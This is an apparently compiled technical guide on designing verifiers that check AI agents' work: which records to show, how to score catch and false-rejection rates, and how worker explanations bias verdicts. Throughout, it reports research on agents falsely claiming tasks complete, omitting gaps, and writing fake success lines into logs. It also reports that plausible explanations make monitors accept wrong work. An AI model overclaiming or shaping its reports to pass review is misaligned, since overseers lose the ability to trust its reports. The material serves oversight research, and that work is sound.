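# Designing independent review of AI work: what the verifier should see and what happens when it is unsure

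## What a verifier does and the two ways it can be wrong

Independent review of AI work means checking what an AI system has produced, or is about to do, before the work is accepted or the action is taken. The AI system under review is the worker, and whatever checks it is the verifier. The verifier can be a second model, an ordinary program or a person. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists code review, content moderation and compliance review among the jobs companies now give to model verifiers. AI developers also use verifiers in training, where the verdict becomes the reward.

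A verifier is needed because workers often report success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied runs in which an agent claimed to have finished but the database showed otherwise. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs ended with such a claim, compared with 3% of failed telecom runs. The telecom share may be lower because the simulated customer could also check the state of things, though one domain is thin evidence. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, agents that recorded a status for their failed runs wrote "success" 75.8% of the time.

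Incomplete work shows the same pattern. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 52.8% of incomplete review runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. A claim of completion can be false even when tests pass. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But when a table's primary or foreign key already spanned several columns, the code stopped before it reached the indexes.

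### What the worker leaves behind

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent that received the request "Track my February spending and update my house-fund report." The agent replied "Done—report updated" after 51 logged events, including 19 tool calls, and several changes to the user's data.

The saved report is the artifact, the finished work that the worker hands over. The environment state is the files, databases and settings as they stand after the work, which a verifier reads directly and not through the worker. Here it includes a stored house-fund goal of $20,000. The action log holds the tool calls and their results, and is written by the surrounding software, not the worker. In this run, the log contains a lookup in the user's Chase bank account that shows Amazon purchases of $1,832.48, but the saved report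 puts them at $1,147. The agent did update the report, so its reply is true on that point, but the report understates the purchases by nearly $700.

The worker also writes explanations, which are text that justifies or reports what it did. An explanation can be as short as "Done—report updated", while a longer one might claim that the worker reconciled every transaction. Reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working toward its answer, such as notes on which account to open.

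Published work often uses similar names for these different records. Sanayei and colleagues use "execution trace" for a record of actions and observations, which is close to an action log. Chen and colleagues use "procedural trace" for a natural-language account of the steps the worker supposedly took. This is an explanation, and the worker may not have taken those steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript" for the whole record of a run, including reasoning, and distinguishes it from the outcome. An agent may end a transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. A designer who reads that "the verifier had the trace" should find out which of these records it had.

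Different parts of the spending task suit different verifiers. A program can compare the stored goal with $20,000. Checking whether the report blames February's overspending on one-off Amazon purchases requires reading it, and Sanayei and colleagues give claims like that to a model that sees only the claim and the passage cited for it. People are slower and more expensive, and Anthropic recommends using their judgments to calibrate the model's.

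### What "independent" can mean

The word covers several separations, and a review can have one without the others.

A verifier has separate evidence when it consults something the worker did not write, such as the bank data, instead of reading only the worker's reply. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate software through its screens, requires such evidence and does not let any agent certify its own completion. A visual verifier checks fresh screenshots to confirm that the requested change is there and that protected fields still show their old values.

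Separate context means that the verifier does not see the conversation in which the worker did the job. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, calls this context independence, and a new session of the worker's own model satisfies it. Song also considers whether the verifier remembers earlier rounds of review on the same artifact and whether its role makes it subordinate to the worker.

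When people think of independent review, most probably picture a separate model first. Choosing a model from a different developer doesn't guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors, as Song points out. A separate model can still help, though. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, gave each verifier a fresh context and hid which model had written each wrong answer. The odds that a verifier accepted a wrong answer were still higher when its own model had written it.

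Older engineering standards define independence by organisation. The IEEE, the engineers' professional body, asks for technical, managerial and financial independence, according to NASA's *IV&V Overview*. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, objects that two companies can meet all these requirements and still share blind spots because they license the same model. Ghanem treats independence as a property of a particular pair of worker and verifier, and says it has to be measured. Suppose a worker errs on 10% of tasks and its verifier, averaged over all tasks, has a 10% chance of missing an error. If the two failures are unrelated, 1% of tasks end in an undetected error. If the same tasks are hard for both, the share exceeds 1% by the covariance across tasks between the worker's chance of erring and the verifier's chance of missing the error.

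### Two rates, and why neither stands alone

Take a verifier that returns one of two verdicts, accept or reject. It can accept faulty work, which is a missed error, or reject correct work, which is a false rejection. Two rates describe it:

- the catch rate H, the share of faulty work that it rejects, so that 1 − H is the share of errors it misses;
- the false rejection rate F, the share of correct work that it rejects.

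A verifier's catch rate and false rejection rate are meaningful only when reported together. A verifier can reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting every spending report without reading it, but it will also reject every correct report. If it accepts everything, its false rejection rate is zero, but it misses every faulty report.

Real verifiers can come close to these extremes. In one condition of the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model qwen3-next-80b rejected 96% of correct recommendations, while every verifier caught at least 94.7% of the flawed ones in every condition. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had models check mathematical solutions that people had already labelled. Ministral-3-14B caught 96.9% of the faulty solutions and Qwen3.6-27B caught 90.8%, but Ministral also rejected 69.1% of the correct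 solutions, against 18.5% for Qwen. Few of Ministral's false rejections seem to reflect real flaws that the labellers overlooked. Mazaheri and Mazaheri read 50 of them by hand and judged 41 simply wrong, eight defensible as a stricter reading, and one a suspected mistake in the label.

Overall accuracy is not a reliable way to compare verifiers because it depends on how common faults are. If one spending report in ten is faulty, a verifier that accepts every report is right 90% of the time without catching any faults. A verifier with H = 0.90 and F = 0.20 is right only 81% of the time, even though it catches nine faults in ten.

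The simplest honest summary is the difference between the rates:

J = H − F

W. J. Youden proposed this index in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for any verifier that rejects faulty and correct work at the same rate, whether it rejects everything, nothing or a random third. A negative value means that the verifier rejects correct work at a higher rate than faulty work.

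Sanayei and colleagues score verifiers this way on 637 pairs of runs. Each pair consists of a run with a planted fault and a matched correct run, the clean control. The verifier Agent-as-a-Judge caught 78% of the faults but also rejected 42% of the controls, for a J of 0.36. Another verifier, Gandalf, caught 74% of the faults when it had the full action log and rejected only 7% of the controls, for a J of 0.67. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) calls the same quantity "discrimination".

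### Discrimination and strictness

J still doesn't show whether a verifier has a low false rejection rate because it tells good work from bad or because it rarely rejects any work, good or bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, measures the ability to tell good from bad separately from the tendency to reject. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard methods for calculating both.

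An error in the work is the signal, and a rejection is the verifier's report that the signal is present. In this model, the verifier gives each piece of work one score for how faulty it looks. Scores for correct work form a bell curve, and scores for faulty work form a second curve that is higher on the scale but overlaps the first. The verifier rejects any work that scores above a certain threshold. Its discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves, and its strictness is the position of the threshold, measured by the criterion c.

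Both follow from H and F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the center. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.20) is −0.84. We can derive the formulas by setting the midpoint between the two curves at zero. The faulty curve then peaks at d′/2, the correct curve peaks at −d′/2, and the line is at c. The share of faulty work above the line gives z(H) = d′/2 − c, and the share of correct work above it gives z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c.

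The higher c is, the less readily the verifier rejects work. At c = 0, it misses errors at the same rate as it rejects correct work. A negative c means it is biased toward rejecting.

Suppose two verifiers each check 100 faulty and 100 correct spending reports. Verifier A has H = 0.90 and F = 0.20, so it misses 10 faulty reports and rejects 20 good ones. Verifier B has H = 0.70 and F = 0.05, so it misses 30 faulty reports and rejects 5 good ones. For A, d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and c is −½ (1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22. For B, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.05) is −1.64, which gives d′ = 2.17 and c = +0.56. The table compares them with the two models from the mathematics experiment, whose J, d′ and c are calculated from the published rates.

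| Verifier | H | F | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 2.17 | +0.56 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.908 | 0.185 | 0.72 | 2.23 | −0.22 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.969 | 0.691 | 0.28 | 1.37 | −1.18 |

Verifiers A and B tell faulty reports from correct ones about equally well. (A test on 100 reports of each kind could not distinguish a d′ of 2.12 from one of 2.17.) They look different because they have different thresholds for rejecting a report. With A's threshold, B would catch 90% of errors and reject 19% of correct reports, which is nearly identical to A's performance. Ministral has a different problem. It is very strict, but its d′ is also well below Qwen's, and under the signal-detection model, changing its threshold would not close that gap.

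Chen and colleagues argue that poor discrimination calls for a more capable model, while a badly placed criterion calls for adjusting how much doubt the verifier needs before it rejects. Better evidence could also improve discrimination. A designer cannot tell from J which problem is present, because J also changes when the criterion moves. Moving B's criterion to c = 0 would raise its J from 0.65 to 0.72 without improving discrimination. d′ is a better guide than J to how a verifier could perform at a different criterion, because J measures performance only at the current one.

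The model assumes that the two curves have the same spread, but faulty work may well be more varied than correct work, since a missing report is far easier to spot than a wrong total. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, sets out a version with unequal spreads. The paper also gives an alternative that assumes no particular shape, which is the area under the curve that plots H against F as the line moves. The formulas also break down at the extremes, because z(1) is infinite, so researchers adjust the counts. Chen and colleagues use the log-linear correction, which adds half a rejection and one item to each group before working out the rates. With this correction, a verifier that rejects all of 100 faulty and 100 correct reports has a d′ of 0 and a c of about −2.6, which is a fair description of it.

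Papers use the same terms for opposite errors, so anyone who takes these numbers from the literature has to check which error each one counts. "False positive" is the most confusing term. Song uses it for a reviewer's finding that matches no planted error, which is a complaint about sound work. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), the false positive rate concerns runs that an agent declared finished but that had failed, so it counts missed errors. "False alarm" is almost as confusing. Chen and colleagues use it for a rejected correct answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, use it for an accepted wrong answer, because they treat correct answers as the signal. Their c also has the opposite sign, so a value of −0.5 means a lenient verifier in their work and a strict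 one in that of Chen and colleagues. The terms "missed error" and "false rejection" are unambiguous.

The designer of a review must decide which records the verifier gets, whether those include the worker's explanation and reasoning, how separate the verifier is from the worker, and exactly what to ask it. The designer must also decide whether, when no clear verdict comes back, the check fails closed and holds the work or fails open and lets it through. Finally, the designer must decide how to test the review and how strict to make it, given how much harm each kind of mistake does.

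## Choosing the records the verifier can inspect

A verifier can catch an error only if the error appears in something it reads. In the house-fund example, the report understates the Amazon purchases, but only the account data in the action log reveals the error. A verifier given only the report would have no reason to reject it, however capable its model. A designer can supply five records: the original request, the artifact, the environment state, the action log and the worker's final message.

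### The original request

A verifier that cannot see the user's request can find contradictions and bad arithmetic, but it cannot tell whether the worker left something out or did something extra. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that had to record one video, recorded three clips and reported that it had finished. Two of the verifiers compared in the paper accepted the run. Recording three clips was a fault only because the user had asked for a single video. The verifier also needs the request to judge permission, since an email in the action log is fine if the user wanted it sent and a serious problem if not.

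The verifier should get the user's own words, because a worker's restatement can narrow the task. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with an "acceptance contract", a list of conditions the finished work must meet. The model that writes the contract receives the request and some metadata about the starting files, but not the worker's log, answer or output. The worker therefore cannot reduce its goal to passing the tests it was given. Another model then looks for a result that would meet every condition and still fail the task, and for a correct result that some condition would reject.

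They tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, by having it rank five recorded attempts at each task. It ranked a passing attempt first on 30 of the 36 tasks that had both passing and failing attempts. A verifier that used the same model but read only the transcript did so on 24. The difference can't be attributed to the contract alone, because the new system could also run checks on the final files. The scoring may also have helped, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts was correct, which favors a system that gives coarse verdicts.

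Even the user's own words leave out some requirements. A customer asking for a refund will not mention that company policy requires the agent to get their confirmation first. In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a separate verifier program for each task and can consult a library of 19,603 domain rules. On tau2-bench, removing the library cut agreement with the official verdicts from 0.79 to 0.47 (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, with missing verdicts counted as wrong). The library's airline and banking rules came from the benchmark's own materials, so a library from elsewhere would probably help less.

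In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found no clear gain from giving their verifier, Gandalf, written guidance on investment-banking conventions. The guidance made Gandalf stricter, so it caught more faults but also rejected more correct work. Many of the criteria it was checking already stated the expected value, which left little for the guidance to add. Policy documents are most likely to help when neither the request nor the criteria state the rules.

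### The artifact and the environment state

The artifact lets the verifier find errors in the finished work, such as a missing section or a total that doesn't match its parts. Its format matters because converting a spreadsheet to plain text can destroy the formulas, layout and references between files, and the verifier may then be unable to tell whether a figure was typed in or calculated. Gandalf avoids this problem by opening files in their original formats after the run has ended. It works in a temporary copy of the worker's environment and cannot alter the worker's output.

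Dücker and colleagues compared Gandalf with verifiers that read other records. Archipelago compares snapshots of the files from before and after the run and grades the text it extracts from the files that changed. Autorubric, an open-source framework for grading work against a checklist (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), read the full log in this comparison but none of the finished files. The table gives the share of criteria that each verifier judged differently from the human labels.

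| Verifier | Main record | Banking tasks | Personal-assistant tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | files and live tools | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | text of changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| Autorubric | action log and messages | 11.1% | 7.6% |

The banking tasks end in spreadsheets and slides, so the text of the changed files holds most of what a verifier needs. The assistant tasks often turn on whether a tool did something, such as sending a message or creating an event, and for these the log was much more useful than the snapshots. On the banking tasks, Autorubric's error rate exceeded Gandalf's most on accounting logic (16.2% against 10.9%) and on figures that had to be recalculated (11.8% against 7.0%). Both depend on how the parts of the finished workbook fit together. Autorubric also did poorly on visual presentation, with 17.0% errors, but Gandalf got 16.1% wrong even with the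 files open, so better records would not have fixed that.

The environment state includes more than the artifact, such as calendar entries and app settings. It can also differ from what is on the screen, because an app may display edited text that it has not saved. VeriCUA, the verifier that Sun, Yu and colleagues built for agents that operate computers and phones, inspects the machine directly after the run by taking new screenshots, opening files and querying databases. It labels observations of the machine "attested" and the worker's plans and claims "asserted", and asserted evidence alone can never satisfy a requirement.

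On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, VeriCUA accepted 13.9% of failed runs, while a model that judged from the final screenshot accepted 27.9%. On ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software, the figures were 5.4% and 24.8%. The false rejection rates were much closer. Counting VeriCUA's abstentions as rejections, they were 28.7% for VeriCUA and 25.0% for the screenshot model on OSWorld, and 40% for both on ScienceBoard. VeriCUA's true false acceptance rate on OSWorld may be lower than 13.9%, because Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of the 28 runs counted as false acceptances were good runs that the benchmark had wrongly marked as failures.

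They also tested what the extra records contribute. On a set of Android tasks, VeriCUA accepted 3 of 41 failed runs, both with screen inspection alone and with added file and database reads. But the added reads cut the false rejection rate from 42.4% to 12.1%. VeriCUA abstains when it cannot settle a requirement, and the added reads raised the share of runs it decided from 45% to 82%. When a verifier abstains in cases of doubt, poor evidence leads it to fail to accept correct work more than to accept faulty work.

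The final state doesn't show what the worker changed unless the verifier also has a snapshot from before the run. If the task is to record one video, for example, the verifier needs an earlier copy of the video folder or reliable dates to tell which videos are new. VeriCUA therefore saves a reference copy of the app storage before the Android worker begins. The final state also reveals little about how a result came about. The worker may have guessed a correct total, and a bank lookup or a notification may leave no trace in the final state.

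### The action log and the worker's final message

The action log shows which account the worker consulted, the order of its actions, whether a tool returned an error and whether the worker took a step nobody asked for. The log is less reliable as evidence of results. A tool can return "success" even when the database has not changed, and a list of editing commands gives a poor idea of how the finished slide looks.

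A "trace" that mixes the log with the worker's own account may contain a recorded call to an email tool, the mail server's reply, and the worker's line "I emailed the report". Only the call and the reply are evidence that an email went out. The log itself can also contain text the worker composed. If a worker runs a command to print "all tests passed", that line enters the log as a real tool result, even though no test ran. Sanayei and colleagues warn that text an agent has written into the state or the log can still mislead a verifier's model-based checks. Showing the verifier the command next to its output helps.

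The final message is the right record for checking requirements about the reply itself, such as whether it answers the question. The verifier also needs it to check for overclaiming, which requires comparing the message's claims with the facts. It is poor evidence for most other purposes, and a persuasive message can sway the verdict. Sanayei and colleagues tested verifiers on 2,586 criteria from personal-assistant tasks. Autorubric, which saw only the request and the final message, reached an F1 of 0.65, while Gandalf, which could also inspect the state, reached 0.92. F1 is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of rejections that are right.

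Autorubric received the full log in one paper and only the worker's message in the other, so its scores in the two papers measure different things.

### How Sauron ties a verdict to its evidence

Sauron, the verifier that Sanayei and colleagues designed, reads both the state and the log. In the house-fund example, it works through 30 criteria in these steps:

1. A smaller model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence, such as the Amazon total and the lookup in the Chase account. It also writes short orientation notes, which do not count as evidence.
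2. An investigator model queries the state and the log, which both stay outside its context. A broad query finds where the house-fund goal is stored, and a narrow one reads the value, $20,000. No reply can exceed 24,000 characters.
3. The investigator submits each finding as a claim with a type and an exact source location. A claim about order must cite two log events. A claim that the log and the state disagree must cite both.
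4. A separate check fetches the cited source. A program compares exact values, and a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage judges the rest. The claim that the worker emailed the report fails at this point, because the check cannot retrieve its source.
5. The investigator proposes a verdict on each criterion. Sauron accepts the verdict only if verified claims support it, and saves a receipt that lists those claims and where they came from.

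Claims that something did not happen need more care. A search that finds no email in the log does not prove that the worker sent none, because the search may have used the wrong word or covered only part of the log. Sauron checks every recorded call before concluding that the worker never called a particular tool. If a criterion covers "all" or "every" item, the evidence must cover the whole set. If the budget runs out before Sauron has settled a criterion, the criterion counts as unmet.

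Sanayei and colleagues removed or replaced parts of Sauron and measured the effect on 860 verdicts. The complete system had an F1 of 0.96.

| Version of Sauron | Change in F1 | Cost relative to the complete system |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the log | −0.15 | 1.00× |
| Whole log placed in the context | +0.01 | 3.03× |
| No checking of claims | −0.03 | 0.60× |
| Separate session for each criterion | −0.01 | 1.63× |

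Losing the log did by far the most damage, though how much depends on the test set. Of the 860 verdicts, 354 came from a suite of planted faults, many of them visible only in the log. The damage would probably be smaller on everyday work, since only about 16% of the criteria in the main personal-assistant set concern how the worker did the job. It is less clear whether the claim checks are worth including. They account for 40% of the cost and add 0.03, and the whole gain comes from checking claims that need interpretation.

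Putting the entire log into the context cost three times as much and brought almost no benefit. The cost can become excessive if a verifier rereads the log for every criterion. Dücker and colleagues stopped running Autorubric with GPT-5.4 after a single banking task cost $189. Queries save less when the question is whether an error occurred anywhere in a run. On TRAIL, a benchmark of 148 recorded runs with labelled errors, Sauron cost $841 and Gandalf cost $441, but Sauron located 73% of the errors in the larger part of the benchmark, compared with 53% for Gandalf.

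### What the log adds when the worker cuts corners

Sanayei and colleagues used 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs to study what happens when a worker's claims don't match its actions. They edited recorded runs in 13 ways, such as deleting a tool call, moving it to after the final reply, or inserting an email that the user had not requested. All the verifiers used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Verifier | Records | Catch rate | False rejection rate | J |
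|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | state and log | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |
| Gandalf | state | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
| Gandalf | state and full log | 74% | 7% | 0.67 |
| Autorubric | final message | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |
| Autorubric | final message and full log | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Archipelago | changed files and final message | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |

Without the log, Gandalf could barely distinguish faulty runs from clean ones, and some faults were impossible for it to detect. In one family of faults, the researchers deleted the action that had produced a result but kept the result, so the faulty run and its control had the same state. The test was therefore bound to favor verifiers with access to the log.

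On ordinary runs, Gandalf performed well without the log, with an F1 of 0.90 on criteria about the worker's process, against 0.97 for Sauron. Some steps leave evidence in the files, and a verifier can often infer the rest from the final message, but that inference is reliable only if the worker reports honestly. A designer who tests a verifier only on honest runs could easily and wrongly conclude that the verifier doesn't need the log.

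### When the log and the state disagree

Verifiers with access to both records did not always compare them. In one family of faults, the researchers changed a value in the state so that it no longer matched what the worker had reported. In another, a tool reported a value that was missing from the state, as if a write had silently failed. Sauron's J was 0.90 on the first family and 1.00 on the second. With the full log, Gandalf scored −0.27 and −0.10, and Autorubric scored −0.94 and −0.20.

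Autorubric could not have succeeded, because it gained only the log and the fault was in the state, which it still could not open. On the first family it received the same material for faulty and clean runs, which should produce a J near 0, but its J was −0.94. The scoring probably explains this, because it counts an abstention as a missed error on a faulty run and as a false rejection on a clean one. A verifier that always answered "I can't tell" would score −1. If that is what happened, Autorubric mostly abstained because it lacked the evidence.

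Gandalf could read both records, so a missing record can't explain its result. The researchers pasted the log into its input and kept its standard instructions. Sauron's investigator is instructed to look for conflicts between the log and the state, and must cite both when it claims to have found one. That difference in instructions probably explains much of the gap, though no experiment isolated it. With 49 pairs in each family, Gandalf's −0.10 amounts to about five pairs and is hard to distinguish from zero, but even zero would mean that it could not detect the fault. Agent-as-a-Judge also had both records and did poorly across all the pairs.

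Reading the full log did have one advantage in catching steps that the worker took in the wrong order. Autorubric scored a perfect 1.00 on these errors, while Sauron scored 0.69. Order may be easier to see in a complete log than through a series of narrow queries.

When records conflict, a verifier needs a rule for which one to trust. In Veritas, the model that writes the verifier program, but not the worker, first receives an "evidence header" that lists the inputs the program will have when it judges a run. If comparing the state before and after the run can settle a requirement, the trajectory cannot override that result, because it includes the worker's messages, and the worker could claim that it canceled a booking when it didn't. If none of the listed inputs can settle a requirement, the program must declare it unchecked rather than invent a test.

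In one customer-service task, the worker had to verify the customer's identity. A program written without these rules accepted the run because a date of birth appeared in the conversation. The Veritas program rejected it because the database held no record of an identity check.

The header's overall effect was smaller on those customer-service tasks, where removing it lowered agreement from 0.79 to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, agreement fell from 0.74 to 0.58, mainly because more programs failed to return a verdict. Attempts without a verdict rose from 15 to 46, while agreement on the rest barely changed. Programs often fail to run when they expect files they will not receive.

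The state should take precedence over the log only when the requirement is about the outcome. A correct total in the report does not show that the worker consulted the Chase account first. Agent-as-a-Verifier marks every condition in advance with the kind of record that may settle it, so the verifier cannot use whichever record is easier to read. For example, if a condition concerns the delivered files, evidence from the log can neither satisfy nor refute it.

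### When part of the log is hidden

A verifier may not get the whole log. Software shortens long histories, bundles several tool calls into one action, or hands part of the job to another agent whose steps the verifier can't see. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) hid parts of the records of about 2,200 runs and pairs of runs from four benchmarks, without changing the runs themselves. They counted how often a verdict that had been correct with the full record became wrong or disappeared.

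The verifier lost 31.0% of its correct verdicts when steps were bundled into one action, 30.9% when delegated steps were hidden, and 20.3% when earlier history was cut. These are averages across seven models and four ways of running the verifier. In each case a bare marker replaced the hidden steps, so the study provides little evidence about written summaries, which would give the verifier more information but could also mislead it.

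Some of the lost verdicts were unstable. In a smaller experiment with two models, asking again with the same shortened record recovered 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts. Restoring the names of the actions and tools, without their arguments or results, recovered 34% to 54%. Restoring the exact record recovered 74% to 83%. A log that lists only which tools ran is thus a weak substitute for one that also keeps their arguments and results.

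On the two benchmarks with a clear accept or reject verdict, verifiers that judged in a single pass later accepted 41.3% of the faulty runs they had correctly rejected before, but rejected only 6.6% of the good runs they had accepted. Both benchmarks concern safety, where the fault is often a particular harmful action, and hiding that action leaves a record with nothing wrong in it.

When steps were bundled, verifiers that first had to decide whether the evidence was sufficient got 10.6% of their previously correct verdicts wrong and abstained on another 24.0%. Single-pass verifiers got 15.8% wrong and abstained on 0.7%.

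Letting the verifier ask for a hidden part helped only partly. Verifiers requested it in 37% of cases. They accepted fewer faulty runs than the single-pass verifiers (26.2%) but rejected more good ones (13.1%). It seems safer to supply the relevant part of the log from the start when a requirement plainly depends on it, and to keep an exact copy of the rest for the verifier to fetch.

### Matching records to requirements

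A piece of work usually has several kinds of requirements, so a verifier may need different records for different parts of its verdict. The table is for a verifier that always has the original request.

| Requirement | Example | Other records needed |
|---|---|---|
| The reply answers the question | The message gives the February total | Final message |
| The deliverable has the right content and form | The spreadsheet calculates its totals | Artifact in its original format |
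| A result is in place | The stored house-fund goal is $20,000 | Environment state after the run |
| The worker made only the requested change | The phone holds one new video | Environment state before and after the run |
| A figure matches its source | The Amazon total agrees with the bank data | Artifact, and the bank data or the log with tool results |
| The worker took a step, or took steps in order | It consulted the Chase account before reporting | Action log with arguments and results |
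| The worker did nothing unauthorized | It sent no email that the user had not requested | Complete action log and any policy on permissions |
| The work follows rules that the request omits | The agent confirmed a refund with the customer first | Policy documents, action log and the customer's messages |
| The worker's claims are true | "Done—report updated" | Final message, environment state and action log |

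## Whether to show the worker's explanation and reasoning

A verifier can check the claims in a worker's final message against the environment state and the action log. In a longer explanation, the worker also argues for its answer, and a good argument can persuade a verifier that has checked nothing. The worker's reasoning can have the same effect, since most of it leads up to the answer. But it can also reveal things that no other record shows, such as that the worker guessed a figure or decided to skip a check. Showing this text is mostly a risk when the verifier is judging whether the result is correct, and mostly useful when it is judging how the worker got there and what it was trying to do.

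### What an explanation does to the verdict

Cai and colleagues measured the effect by changing only the text attached to the answers. Their benchmark, JUPE, has a main set of 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that models often misdescribe. Each question comes with one candidate answer, and 96 of the answers are wrong. Fourteen models acted as verifiers. They saw the image, question and answer, but no answer key, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

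In one condition, the answer came with the reasoning the answering model had written alongside it. In another, it came with a plain justification the model wrote afterwards. Two controls used text that did not support the answer. The empty control used stock phrases about examining the image carefully, and the mismatched control used reasoning about a different question from the same field.

| Text attached to the answer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Change in c | Change in d′ |
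|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | +0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | +0.45 | +0.09 |
| Empty text | 45.5% | 25.1% | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched reasoning | 74.5% | 54.0% | −0.95 | +0.05 |

The table reverses the sign that Cai and colleagues give c, so a positive change means more leniency.

When the worker's reasoning was attached, the verifiers accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. Their ability to tell the two apart did not clearly change (95% confidence interval for the change in d′: −0.10 to +0.31).

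Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because gains on right answers offset most of the losses on wrong ones. The accuracy of one verifier, Gemma 3-27B, rose by 1.7 to 6.7 points while its catch rate fell by 8.3 to 10.4 points. A designer who tracked only accuracy would have concluded that explanations helped this verifier.

The effect extended beyond borderline cases. When a verifier had called an answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led it to accept the same answer 36% to 39% of the time, and 23% of the time it switched to "definitely correct". Some of these reversals are due to instability, since the empty text also produced them, but at rates of only 10% and 7%.

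The controls suggest that the leniency comes from text that supports the particular answer, not from the presence of text. Empty text made the verifiers slightly stricter. Mismatched reasoning made all 14 verifiers much stricter, and they rejected more than half of the right answers. A worker that gets the right result but explains it badly could therefore have its work rejected.

Cai and colleagues also tested deliberately persuasive explanations, which were no more effective on average than plain ones. The catch rate was 29.9%. A worker that sincerely explains a wrong answer can harm the review as much as one that is trying to persuade.

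Two verifiers did not become more lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 63.5% with the reasoning, and was the verifier least affected by mismatched text. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 28.1% to 34.4% and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also improved with the empty text, so the content of the explanations can't be the whole reason. On a separate set of image questions, explanations made Luna accept more wrong answers.

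Gemini 3.1 Pro may have resisted partly because it reasoned more. The researchers ran every verifier at the lowest reasoning level its provider offered, which was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and "none" for the GPT models. But more reasoning probably doesn't fully solve the problem, since explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when Cai and colleagues asked verifiers to reason before giving a verdict.

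The main set was also hard for these verifiers, whose J was only 0.19 without any explanation. On a set of 70 easy questions, the verifiers themselves answered 93.2% correctly. Persuasive explanations lowered the catch rate on this set from 83.7% to about 77%, roughly half the drop on the main set. Even a verifier that can find the right answer may accept a wrong one that comes with a persuasive explanation.

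In one of the smaller tests, an explanation raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it was in the same response as the answer, and by about 0.14 when it was separate. In another, a plain explanation lowered the catch rate from 73.0% to 57.5%, and a red box around the object named in the answer lowered it further, to 50.3%. The box marked the object correctly, but the object was the wrong answer. Highlighted cells or quoted passages that a worker selects to support its claim could have a similar effect, even if they are accurate.

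### Longer reasoning and stronger verifiers

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) makes a similar comparison on text questions, using the long reasoning that current models write before they answer. The paper reports each type of error as a share of all answers. The table converts these shares into the two rates for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The worker, Qwen3-8B, answered 116 of 500 questions correctly. Each cell gives the figure without the reasoning, then with it.

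| Verifier | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 1.02 → 0.65 | +0.50 → +1.39 |
| GPT-4o | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% | 1.73 → 1.51 | +0.35 → +0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 1.49 → 1.40 | +0.62 → −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 1.88 → 1.59 | +0.37 → −0.64 |

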